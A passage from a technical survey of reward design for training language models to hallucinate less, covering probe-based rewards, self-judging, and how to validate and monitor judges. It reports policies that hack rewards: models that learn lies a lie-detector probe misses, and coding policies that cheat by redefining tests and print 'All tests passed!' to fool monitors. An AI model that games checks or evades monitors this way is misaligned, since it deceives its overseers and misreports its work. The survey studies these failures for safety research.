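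The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongFact. Detail is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1. The win rate is against the base model, with GPT-4.1 comparing the answers.

| Method | Precision | Detail | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.685 | 0.614 | – |
| Model's own estimate that a claim is true | 0.718 | 0.232 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 0.672 | 0.729 | 95.0 |
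| Truthfulness model only | 0.793 | 0.633 | 36.8 |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6 |

Using only the model's own estimates raised precision slightly but removed more than 60% of the detail, which made the answers too cautious. The truthfulness model gave the highest precision, but GPT-4.1 judged the answers much less favorably. Adding the checklist restored the detail because omitting a known fact lowered the reward.

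KLCF therefore supports using the policy's own knowledge, but not trusting its judgments. The labels came from Wikipedia, and Li and colleagues warn that treating the base model's knowledge as the standard could reinforce the model's mistakes. The method also cannot teach new facts, a limitation they accept because they want the model to express only what it has learned.

Sharing parameters also saves memory, because neither a live self-judge nor a frozen copy obtained by switching off an adapter needs a second set of weights. KLCF saves time by doing no searches during training, a saving that doesn't come from sharing parameters. Its factual rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a search-based reward. That is about eight times faster, although the paper calls it a 5.4-fold reduction. KLCF also needs 20 hours of one-time preparation.

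A live judge may also improve along with the policy, as the self-judging agent in *StraTA* appeared to do. This is an advantage in tasks where training teaches new skills, but it matters less for factual recall, where such training adds little knowledge.

### A theorem in favour of sharing

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, argue that shared parameters leave less room for reward hacking. Their system translates a planning task from ordinary language into a formal description, which a program called a solver tries to solve. One 7-billion-parameter model plays three roles: an actor that writes the description, a judge that predicts whether the solver will succeed, and an editor that repairs descriptions that fail. The roles share about 95% of the parameters. The actor can hack the solver's verdict by omitting a constraint, which makes the problem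 easier to solve but different from the one the user described.

The theorem considers a small update to the actor and defines a hacking gradient:

g = gradient of the actor's reward − a × gradient of true correctness

where a is a positive constant. For an update of length 1, the largest increase in reward that correctness does not explain is the length of g, restricted to the directions in which the update may move. If g has random components of typical size σ, this length grows with the square root of the number of available directions:

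separate models: about σ√P

shared backbone: at most about σ√h

P is the number of parameters in a separate actor, and h is the number in the actor's own head when the backbone is shared. Each role's own part contains about 1.67% of the shared model's parameters. If the separate actor were as large as the whole shared model, the worst case would be nearly eight times as large with separate models as with a shared backbone.

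The theorem's smaller bound applies only to updates that leave the judge and editor unaffected, and it depends on the strong assumption that the training gradients for these two roles together cover every direction in the backbone. Under that assumption, any change to the backbone would affect the judge, the editor, or both, so the actor could hack the reward only through its own head.

That assumption is hard to defend for a backbone with more than six billion parameters. The main training run used about 12,000 calls to the solver. Even if every call produced one independent gradient for the judge and another for the editor, they would cover at most 24,000 directions. For incomplete coverage, Zhang and colleagues give the bound σ√(h + k), where k is the number of uncovered directions. If only the directions seen in training count as covered, k is almost the size of the backbone, and the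 bound is about 98% of the bound for separate models. Gradients over all possible tasks might cover more directions, but many of these would barely affect the judge or editor, and the theorem still treats them as completely unavailable for hacking.

The theorem also excludes from its comparison any update that changes the judge, including one that makes it more lenient. Actual training allows such updates because it adds the objectives of the three roles together, so a larger gain by the actor can outweigh a slightly worse judge. In this planning system, the solver's results pull the judge back towards accurate predictions, but a model that judges its own factual claims without references has no such correction.

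The experiments do not settle the matter either. On a planning test with disguised names, the shared model succeeded on 71% of tasks and three separate models on none. But success means the solver found a plan, which is also what the actor's reward measures. If the separate models had hacked this reward, they should have scored well on the test, so their score of zero suggests that they failed to learn the task at all.

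Adding the judge to the shared system reduced hacking. Among descriptions that the solver could solve, the share that misrepresented the task fell from 33.3% to 6.4%. This result supports using a judge trained on outside results, but it doesn't show how a shared judge compares with a separate one.

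## Taking the reward from the model's own activations

The reward can come from a language model's activations instead of a written verdict. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while reading a claim, and some of them differ systematically between true and false claims. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a probability that the claim is false, which can serve as the reward. Probes take little compute to run, and in two studies from 2026 they assessed answers better than the same models did when asked directly. A policy can still hack this reward, in ways that depend on whether the probe reads a frozen copy of the network or the policy itself.

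### How a probe works

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. The list has 2,048 numbers in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, describe a linear probe for claims that a source text does not support. A frozen model reads the source, the question and the answer. A program takes the activations from a middle layer, averages them over the answer's tokens, puts them on a common scale and compresses them to 512 numbers, x. The probe then calculates

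probability of hallucination = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·x + b

Here w is a list of 512 weights and b is a constant. If x had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 2 and 1 and b = −0.9, then z would be 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 1.0 and the probability would be about 0.73.

The researchers used a standard procedure to fit w and b to 15,090 answers in which people had marked every unsupported passage. The fit aimed to give high probabilities to answers with such a passage and low probabilities to the others. The language model's own weights stayed fixed.

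Averaging over tokens can hide a small error, because a wrong date may take up three tokens of a 300-token answer and so make up only 1% of the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* used one after simpler probes proved very sensitive to length and easy to evade as the policy's answers grew longer during training. That experiment did not concern factual claims, but long biographies pose the same difficulty.

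### Training a policy to correct itself

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, published *Features as Rewards* in February 2026. The paper used probes to train the chat model Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less in long factual answers. The reward was based on how well the model corrected or retracted false claims it had already made, not on its original answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, produced the labels. Gemma wrote about 77,000 answers, and Gemini extracted about five million claims from them and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim by correcting it, retracting it or standing by it, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while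 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

The researchers trained four probes on these labels. One finds the words that make up a claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has succeeded.

In each training step, the policy writes answers and a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads them. Where the probability that a claim is false reaches 0.7, the policy writes several responses to that claim. In one published example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, then interrupted itself to say he won seven. The frozen copy reads each response, and the correction or retraction probe scores it. As in GRPO, the update compares the responses within each group. Training lasted 360 steps.

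The frozen copy also acts as an ordinary text judge. It checks that a response is readable and specific about what was wrong, and a response that fails gets no credit from the probes. This makes it harder for the policy to raise the score with meaningless text. The text judge does not assess whether the response is true, so the factual part of the reward comes from the probes.

A correction can earn up to 0.95, but a retraction only about 0.62. If a retraction is almost certain to succeed, the policy therefore earns more from a correction only when the probe estimates the correction's chance of success at above about 62%. This is the same kind of threshold as in the reward for "I don't know", applied to one claim. The program also adjusts the reward for retractions during training to keep the share of retractions near 40%.

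Gemma gets no reward for standing by a flagged claim, even if the claim is true, so it learned to trust the flag completely. Before training, it left more than a third of the wrongly flagged claims unchanged. Afterwards it corrected or retracted practically all of them, and each answer lost about one true claim as a result.

### What the 58% reduction measures

Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out questions than the untrained Gemma produces when writing without interruptions. The final grader is again Gemini with web search. The 58% reduction also depends on using the probes after training. The probes flag claims as the policy writes, and the policy inserts its correction or retraction before continuing. In the full system, the policy writes 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim. A majority vote decides between correcting and retracting, and the probe picks the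 best candidate of that kind.

The table shows these parts separately, as averages over three runs calculated from the published counts. The net count subtracts false claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted, and adds true claims that it wrongly changed.

| Model and procedure | False claims per answer | Net count | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no interruptions | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
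| Trained, no interruptions | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10 |
| Untrained, with probes and corrections | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| Trained, with probes and corrections | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57 |
| Trained, choosing among 32 candidates | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58 |

Training alone, without the probes, reduces hallucinations by only 10%. The probes and corrections reduce them by 31% without any training. Adding training raises that reduction to 57%, a larger gain than training gives alone. Choosing among 32 candidates adds only about one percentage point.

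Most of the reduction occurs because a correction in the text leads the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The correction may prevent later claims from building on the error, or it may make the model more careful in general. The reader still sees the original false claim before its correction.

The policy achieved the 10% while making almost as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 compared with 63.6), and Gemini preferred its answers to the untrained model's 50.9% of the time. With corrections inserted, the number of claims fell to about 59, but the share that were false fell much more, from 28% to 16%.

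The corrections sometimes go badly wrong. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the policy said it knew of no such case, then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said. The researchers found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, with the same instructions and search tools. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probes learn to accept it too, and the test does not reveal the error. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but does not replace an independent test.

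### Whether the probes stayed accurate

The detection probes worked about as well on the trained policy's activations as on the original model's. They caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% afterwards, and false alarms rose from 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. This is a weak test of whether training teaches the policy to evade the probes, because false claims that the probes missed did not increase the reward. The reward depended only on the policy's responses to claims the probes had flagged.

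The correction and retraction probes did supply the reward, so their accuracy is more informative. When the researchers used them to choose among 32 responses, about 55% of the caught hallucinations ended in a successful correction or retraction. The result was the same whether the probes ran on the original network or the trained one. Without this selection, training raised the success rate from 17% to 52%, as graded by Gemini. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the probes' errors, Gemini's grades should not have risen so much.

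One reason may be that reinforcement learning often changes a network's internal representations only slightly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked individual features, patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning, through a GRPO run. The changes were gradual and concentrated in about ten features. The largest change was 0.060 in layer 27 and 0.013 in layer 6. Goodfire's probes read layers 20 and 30 of a 48-layer model, well before its output. However, the feature study did not measure how far training might move the features if moving them raised the reward.

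### Frozen and live readers

A frozen reader always gives the same text the same score, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. With a live reader, the policy's weights also determine the activations that the probe reads. Suppose the probe initially assigns a 0.9 probability of being false to the claim that Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* appeared in 1790. After 100 training steps, that probability is still 0.9 with a frozen reader, but it might be 0.4 with a live reader because training has changed the activations, even though the claim is still false.

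*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write useful practice tasks, applies its probe to a frozen copy of the model for this reason. A frozen copy often needs no extra memory, because many training programs already keep one for the KL penalty. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) based part of its reward on a network's internal representation of the text. The trained policy won 90.8% of its comparisons when that network was frozen and 87.1% when it changed during training. That experiment measured general answer quality, not truthfulness.

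The danger of a live reader also depends on the training method. A method that adds the probe's output to the training objective and calculates how each weight affects that output searches directly for activations that score well on the probe. GRPO does not search for them directly, and the same is true when it is used with a live text judge.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried a frozen and a live reader on a 1-billion-parameter model. In the frozen version, a probe scored the untrained model's answers once, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still detected toxicity well afterwards (AUC 0.977). In the live version, a penalty acted on the activations during ordinary fine-tuning. The probes used in training ended with AUCs between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974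 without the penalty, which suggests slight evasion. New probes trained after fine-tuning recovered most of the lost AUC. These results come from single runs, and toxicity is much easier to recognise from the text than a false date is.

### Honesty or evasion

Goodfire argues that a frozen reader lets training continue without the policy learning to evade the monitors. A frozen reader does stop the policy from evading them by changing its activations, but the policy can still learn to produce false text that the original network doesn't recognise as false.

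*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows that this can happen. Cundy and Gleave used conversations with one truthful answer and one that contradicted information given earlier, so they knew which answers were lies. A probe on the original model's activations helped to label the training data. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the probe caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO.

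If the probe catches a share t of all lies, the average lie is worth

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than the value of a truthful answer whenever t is above one third. Nevertheless, policies trained with a probe that caught fewer than about 70% of lies gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Average lies would not have paid at a catch rate near 70%, so the policies must have moved towards lies that the probe tended to miss. Since the probe read only the original model, they did this through their text.

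The same training produced mostly honest policies when the probe caught more than about 90% of lies. At a catch rate near 70%, the policy stayed close to its honest starting point only if the KL penalty was strong enough. Exploration also mattered. DPO, which does not try out new answers during training, produced policies that lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates. The probe's design may matter too. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which policies learned during reinforcement learning to evade ordinary linear probes but not attention-based ones.

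Cundy and Gleave's reward scored an undetected lie above the truth. A hallucination reward normally scores an undetected error the same as a correct answer, so a policy that can answer correctly gains nothing by giving an error instead. On a question it can't answer, however, an error that the probe misses earns more than an abstention. The incentive to find such errors is then much the same as under Cundy and Gleave's reward, and it is strongest on obscure facts.

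### Probes compared with text judges

Rathmayr and colleagues compared probes with written verdicts on 2,700 answers that people had checked against a source. For the written verdict, they asked the same model whether any part of the answer was unsupported and used the probability it gave to "Yes". Two of the three researchers, Kovács and Recski, had earlier trained LettuceDetect, a smaller model that marks unsupported text.

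| Detector | Trained on labelled answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, written verdict | No | 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, written verdict | No | 0.728 |
| LettuceDetect-large | Yes | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, probe | Yes | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, probe | Yes | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5-14B probe averaged with LettuceDetect-large | Yes | 0.924 |

The probes did much better than the written verdicts of the same models, but the probes were trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the models wrote their verdicts from instructions alone. LettuceDetect, which was trained on the same labels but doesn't use a probe, came within 0.03 of the best single probe. Much of the probes' advantage therefore probably comes from the labels rather than from reading activations.

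Goodfire's comparison has the same limitation. The untrained Gemma wrote 256 responses to each caught hallucination. Choosing among them with the probes resolved 34% of the hallucinations, compared with 22% when Gemma gave each response a written score. But the probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers also trained the policy on Gemma's written scores, and it hallucinated more. They did not repeat that run with the final method, so the result is only weak evidence against a written self-judge.

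The cost advantage also depends on whether the labels are counted. Goodfire's researchers estimate that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 in search fees with Gemini as the judge, compared with about $3,800 for the probes, roughly a ninetyfold difference. That estimate leaves out the cost of the labels. Checking five million claims twice, ten to a request, takes about a million requests, and grading the corrections and retractions took about 660,000 more. If each request used one search at the same price, the labels would have cost about $58,000. Including them would reduce the advantage to five- or sixfold for a single training run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

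Labels can be much cheaper for other tasks. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a reward probe for rubric criteria with 3,766 labels that cost about $2.43. A probe saves little compared with a judge that answers in one word, since both need a single pass through the network, but it saves a lot compared with judges that search the web or write out their reasoning.

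A probe can't look anything up, and the activations may contain no sign of an error if the network is as confident in it as in a fact. The probe may still learn from its labels that certain kinds of claim, such as citations of obscure court cases, are often false. Learning this helps on average, but the probe would also penalise true claims of the same kind.

However, the probe can use activations from a network other than the policy's. Rathmayr and colleagues ran answers from six models through separate models, and leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered AUC by only about 0.02. A probe on an unrelated network might catch errors that don't show up in the policy's own activations, but they tested only detection, not policy training.

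Probes can also become less useful as the policy improves. For two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 score of about 0.40 at its default threshold, compared with 0.76 overall. Successful training also lowers the hallucination rate, so a threshold that worked at the start may later produce too many false alarms. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* adds that even an accurate probe gives almost no training signal if it scores all of the current policy's outputs nearly the same.

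Combining detectors can offset some of these weaknesses, as the last row of the table shows. Goodfire's researchers suggest using a verifier that needs more compute only when the probe is uncertain. This would preserve most of the reduction in compute, but it would miss false claims that the probe rates as true with high confidence.

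## Choosing the judge and supervising the run

Before training, a team has to decide what the judge may see, how large it should be, which model family it comes from, and whether it stays fixed. The team then has to measure the judge's errors, decide how to handle answers it flags, and watch for signs that the policy is learning to exploit those errors.

### Evidence, size, family and updates

The information given to the judge probably matters most. The judge should get the correct answers to the training questions if they are known, and retrieved passages otherwise. If neither is available, having the judge answer the question first helps only when it can answer correctly.

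The judge's size matters less when it has a good reference. In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve problems about images and text in short, structured steps. The judge compared each solution with a reference solution, counted the matching steps and lowered the reward if some of them rested on invented facts. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the trained model averaged 63.5% on five benchmarks, which measure correct answers rather than hallucinations. A 14-billion-parameter judge raised the average to 66.2%, and a 235-billion-parameter judge added only one more percentage point.

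A stronger judge seems to help more when it has no reference to check against. In the main experiment of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Qwen3-4B learned to write programs and could cheat by redefining the function that tested them. A judge flagged answers that looked like cheating, and the training program penalised them. Four judges did about equally well on labelled answers before training, but Qwen3-4B solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge and only 12.7% with Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3-235B but hurt GLM 5.1, so reasoning is not a reliable substitute for a better model.

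The evidence for choosing a judge from a particular model family is weak. When Xu and colleagues repeated their training with judges from other developers, the policy scored 66.9% with Gemini-3.5-Flash and 67.5% with GPT-5.5, compared with 67.2% with the large Qwen judge. When Wen and colleagues gave their judges Wikipedia passages, it made practically no difference whether a judge shared the policy's weights. A team that has evidence to give the judge can pick the most accurate one its budget allows and keep a model from another family for checking. If the judge has no evidence, a copy of the policy is a poor choice because it shares the policy's factual errors.

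The judge should stay fixed during a run. The coding experiment gives another reason for this, at least for probes. Its probe read the activations of the policy being trained, and a flag lowered the reward. The policy first learned to write cheating programs that the probe would have missed even on the original network. Once cheating was common, the policy's activations also shifted, and the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original network would have prevented this drop, but not the earlier evasion. The experiment did not test a text judge that changed with the policy.

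### Detectors built for the task

Another option is to train a small model only to find hallucinations. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about satellite and aerial images. Three large models decided by majority vote whether answers from many different models contained hallucinations. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was trained on about 43,000 labelled answers to report the type of error, its likely cause and the part of the image that contradicts it. The detector is also given the correct answer, which makes its task easier.

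The policies were Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. A policy writes a draft, and if the detector finds a hallucination, the policy revises the draft with the help of the detector's report. The reward is

0.40 × correct answer + 0.20 × faithfulness + 0.20 × improvement + 0.10 × format + 0.10 × safe revision

Faithfulness is 1 if the detector finds no hallucination in the final response. Improvement is 1 if the revision made the response much more faithful, 0.5 if nothing changed, and 0 if the revision made it much less faithful, which penalises revisions that spoil a correct answer.

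Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 47.3% to 58.9% for the smallest model and from 68.9% to 72.2% for the largest. During training, the detector found fewer and fewer hallucinations in the smallest model's final responses, but the rate in its first drafts stayed high. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training questions, which they had chosen for their difficulty.

The reward formula may also be responsible. Suppose the answer is correct and the response gets full marks for format and safety. A clean first draft that stays unchanged scores 0.5 for improvement and 0.90 in total, while a draft whose hallucination the policy removes scores 1 for improvement and 1.00 in total. The method compares responses within a group, as GRPO does, and updates only the final response. A clean draft in a group of successful repairs therefore gets a negative advantage, and the update makes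 it less probable. This effect is small early in training, because an unsuccessful repair scores at most about 0.80. As repairs improve, the incentive to write a clean draft weakens. Giving clean drafts the full improvement score would remove the problem.

The hallucination rates also come from the detector that supplied the reward, so they can't show whether the policy learned to make errors the detector misses. The accuracy gains don't have this weakness, but a correct answer can still contain invented details.

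### Measuring the judge before training

The team should measure the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates on answers sampled from the policy. The rates can be very different on another model's answers, as Zhou found when Llama judged both its own wrong answers and Qwen's.

A few hundred labelled answers are enough for a first estimate of the judge's error rates. Suppose the policy writes 500 answers, and people or an answer key mark 200 as correct and 300 as wrong. If the judge accepts 180 of the correct answers and 60 of the wrong ones, its true-positive rate is 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 0.20, with a 95% interval for the false-positive rate of roughly 0.155 to 0.245. If accepted answers score +1 and rejected ones −1, an abstention reward of +0.10 would make answering score better on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. The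 uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone means the right abstention reward could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.15.

If several models judge together, the team has to measure the whole pipeline. Baichuan's claim extractor, for example, recovered only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found. Suppose the extractor misses false claims as often as true ones, and the verifier accepts 10% of the false claims it receives. Then 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.10, or about 34%, of false claims go unpunished, which is more than three times the verifier's own error rate. The 73% also measures only agreement with GPT-5, which may itself miss claims.

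*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of such a validation, though for safety rather than truthfulness. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful, and the procedure would suit any judge that returns probabilities.

The researchers fixed the wording of the question to Jev, then used 100 labelled answers to find the lowest confidence at which at least 95% of Jev's verdicts were right, which was 0.93. Verdicts above this threshold stand, and less confident ones can go to a stronger, more expensive judge.

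On a larger labelled set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2%) but never confidently flagged a harmless one. All its confident errors therefore favoured the policy, and none would have been sent to the stronger judge. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 reduced these misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but would have increased the share of all answers sent to the stronger judge from 19% to 63%.

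Adding a second cheap judge would have helped less than you would expect from its accuracy. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, confidently missed about as many harmful answers as Jev did, and 15 of its misses were among Jev's 30. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about three.

When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 labelled answers for $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of the answers in every set, and the new one had the same one-sided weakness. These checks are cheap enough to repeat after every change of judge. But the labelled answers came from public test sets, not from the policies the researchers later trained, so the miss rate on the policies' own answers could have been higher or lower than 11.2%.

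### Penalising or dropping flagged answers

A team may also keep its existing reward and add a monitor, which is a judge or probe that only flags suspect answers. The training program can subtract a penalty from a flagged answer's score or drop the answer from the update.

Suppose more detailed answers earn a higher reward, and the policy writes four biographies of one person. Two contain invented details and score 0.9 each. The other two contain none and score 0.6 each. The monitor flags one of the first two. The table compares GRPO's advantages when the program subtracts 0.9 from the flagged answer's score and when it drops that answer before calculating the mean.

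| Biography | Score before the monitor | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented details, missed | 0.9 | +1.15 | +1.41 |
| Invented details, flagged | 0.9 | −1.61 | – |
| Honest | 0.6 | +0.23 | −0.71 |
| Honest | 0.6 | +0.23 | −0.71 |

The penalty makes the flagged biography less probable and the honest ones slightly more probable. If the flagged biography is dropped instead, it has no effect on the update, and the honest ones become less probable because the biography the monitor missed scores higher. But the penalty also gives the policy more information about what the monitor flags, which could help it learn to avoid flags.

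Both effects appeared in the coding experiment, which ran each set-up ten times. Dropping the answers that a probe flagged stopped the policy's activations from shifting to evade the probe, but the policy still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Dropping the answers that a text judge flagged did not help. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more reliably. But when the penalty rose in proportion to the monitor's score and had twice the usual weight, the final policy gave almost only incorrect answers in 40% of runs.

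If the penalty is too small, cheating can still earn more than an honest attempt. In this experiment, a program that passed the tests earned 3.5 and one that ran but failed them earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns about 1.25, after allowing for false alarms. If the chance of success falls below 20%, cheating earns more on average. This suggests that factual training should include enough questions that the policy can answer. In the coding runs without a monitor, replacing hard problems with easier ones reduced the share of runs that ended in cheating from 100% to 60%.

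That calculation assumes that the monitor errs at random. The researchers simulated such monitors by randomly flipping correct labels. At 70% accuracy, the simulated monitors worked at least as well as real monitors that were more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a policy to exploit, whereas it can learn which answers a real monitor tends to misread. For example, some of the cheating programs printed "All tests passed!", and others came with an explanation that made them look harmless.

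*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also includes a test on factual text, in which the policy wrote one-paragraph biographies. The reward combined the number of facts, the share that were true and a quality score. The policy learned to add many facts at the expense of truth, and penalties from the original judge did nothing to stop this. With a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier subjects, the rate of such biographies fell by 86.2 percentage points, back to its level before training. This drop required both the better judge and the lower threshold.

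The probe did much worse on the biographies. It caught 68% of the bad answers in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy changed. The improved version reduced the rate of bad answers by only nine points. Dropping flagged answers worked slightly worse than penalising them on this task. For factual text, the best-supported choice is therefore a penalty from a capable text judge that flags readily, though the evidence comes from one small policy.

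### The share and the amount of accepted errors

Once training has started, the team can track both the judge's false-positive rate and the number of accepted hallucinations among all answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers contain hallucinations before training, and the judge accepts 80 of them. After training, 100 of 1,000 answers contain hallucinations, and the judge accepts 50. The false-positive rate has risen from 20% to 50% because training reduced the number of detected hallucinations faster than the number of missed ones, but users would see fewer of both. If the number of accepted hallucinations had risen above 80, the policy would have been shifting toward errors that the judge misses.

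Lee and colleagues use this distinction to decide whether a run passes. A second safety model, Qwen3Guard, scored the answers without affecting the reward. In their main run with a Llama policy, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful requests. This percentage fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, clearly in seven of them, but the answers Jev confidently passed usually made up a larger share of the remaining harmful answers.

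Replacing the probability with a reward of 0 or 1 had the opposite effect, raising the amount of confidently passed harm by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A standard test would not have shown this increase, because the policy's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%. The binary reward also gave no learning signal in 92% of groups of answers to harmful requests, compared with 70% to 75% for the probability.

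A graded reward isn't always the better choice. Wang's policies hacked their judges extensively under a graded reward, and Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a binary reward prevented padding in factual answers. The rise under the binary safety reward was also clear only for medical and mental-health requests, and another checking model found no significant change for those requests.

Models used for checking can also exaggerate a problem. Two people labelled 200 answers from late in training. Of the answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful". However, the two annotators often disagreed. People with access to sources should agree more often about a date or a name, so a hand check is likely to be more conclusive in factual training than it was here.

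### Re-scoring saved answers with another judge

A team can check whether a policy is learning tricks that work only on its own judge by saving answers at several points in training and having a model from another family score them. Xu and colleagues did this with 1,000 training questions and 16 answers to each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash scored the answers using the same instructions and reference solutions as the training judge, Qwen3-235B. The table shows the average rewards.

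| Training step | Qwen3-235B (training judge) | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.602 | 0.600 | 0.618 |
| 100 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.825 |
| 200 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.891 |

The rewards from the other two judges correlated with the training judge's at 0.937 to 0.948, and the researchers conclude that the reward signal is not specific to Qwen. But the training judge's average reward rose by 0.318, while the others' rose by 0.267 and 0.273, so about 15% of the apparent improvement did not appear in the other judges' rewards. A correlation can't show this gap, because it stays the same if one judge adds the same amount to every score. The correlations were also bound to be high, since all the rewards shared the same rule-based parts. The gap is small, and the policy's accuracy did improve, but a team should watch for this kind of trend.

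Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, used judges from different model families for training and for the final evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to talk to a simulated dementia patient. During training, a much larger Qwen3.5 model judged whole conversations, and a program derived further rewards from the patient's recorded distress and resistance. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the trained model on 200 new scenarios. The trained model averaged 0.82 for quality of care, up from 0.47 before training. The researchers also checked the results with a DeepSeek judge, and ten caregivers and experts preferred the trained model to the alternatives. This is good evidence that training did more than raise scores from the Qwen judge, but none of the scores measure hallucination.

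Agreement between judges does not show that they are right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and two judges both accept these 600 along with the same 300 wrong answers. Their verdicts match on every answer, with a correlation of 1, yet a third of the answers they accept are wrong. This can happen when both models have learned the same false claim or both tend to accept answers written in a confident style.

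In the coding experiment, the accuracy of the training judge, Qwen3-235B, fell by 43% during the runs that the researchers re-examined. Three judges from other developers weren't used in those runs, but their accuracy on the same answers also fell, by 30% to 34%. Comparing the training judge with the others would therefore have revealed only a small part of the loss of accuracy. Stronger models don't necessarily solve this. The human audit found ten harmful answers among those that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them.

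A growing gap between the judges is therefore a good reason to stop and read the answers, but the judges can agree and still be wrong, so a team also needs to run a held-out check at every checkpoint. If the acceptance rate rises while accuracy stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting the judge, even if every other model agrees with the verdicts.

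## Testing whether the trained model hallucinates less

A higher score on a factuality test is weak evidence that a trained model makes fewer false claims. Amatya and colleagues showed this in October 2026 by retraining models with five published methods. They first followed each paper's set-up as closely as they could, then applied all five methods to one model and gave every version the same tests. They could not fully reproduce any of the methods. On the shared tests, no method clearly beat the untrained model, apart from one artifact and one small gain.

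The five methods are FLAME, KnowRL, *FactAlign*, *FAITH* and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a fact-checking program to label whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, and trains the model on these labels instead of preference pairs. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each training question six times, uses the answers to estimate whether it knows the fact and how consistently it answers, and writes that estimate into the prompt. PPO then trains the model on a reward that combines correctness with the estimate, and a second model corrects the answers using passages from Wikipedia.

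### Results in the original set-ups

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: gain in biography precision over standard training (points) | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained: gain in F1 (points) | +24.8 | −2.6 |
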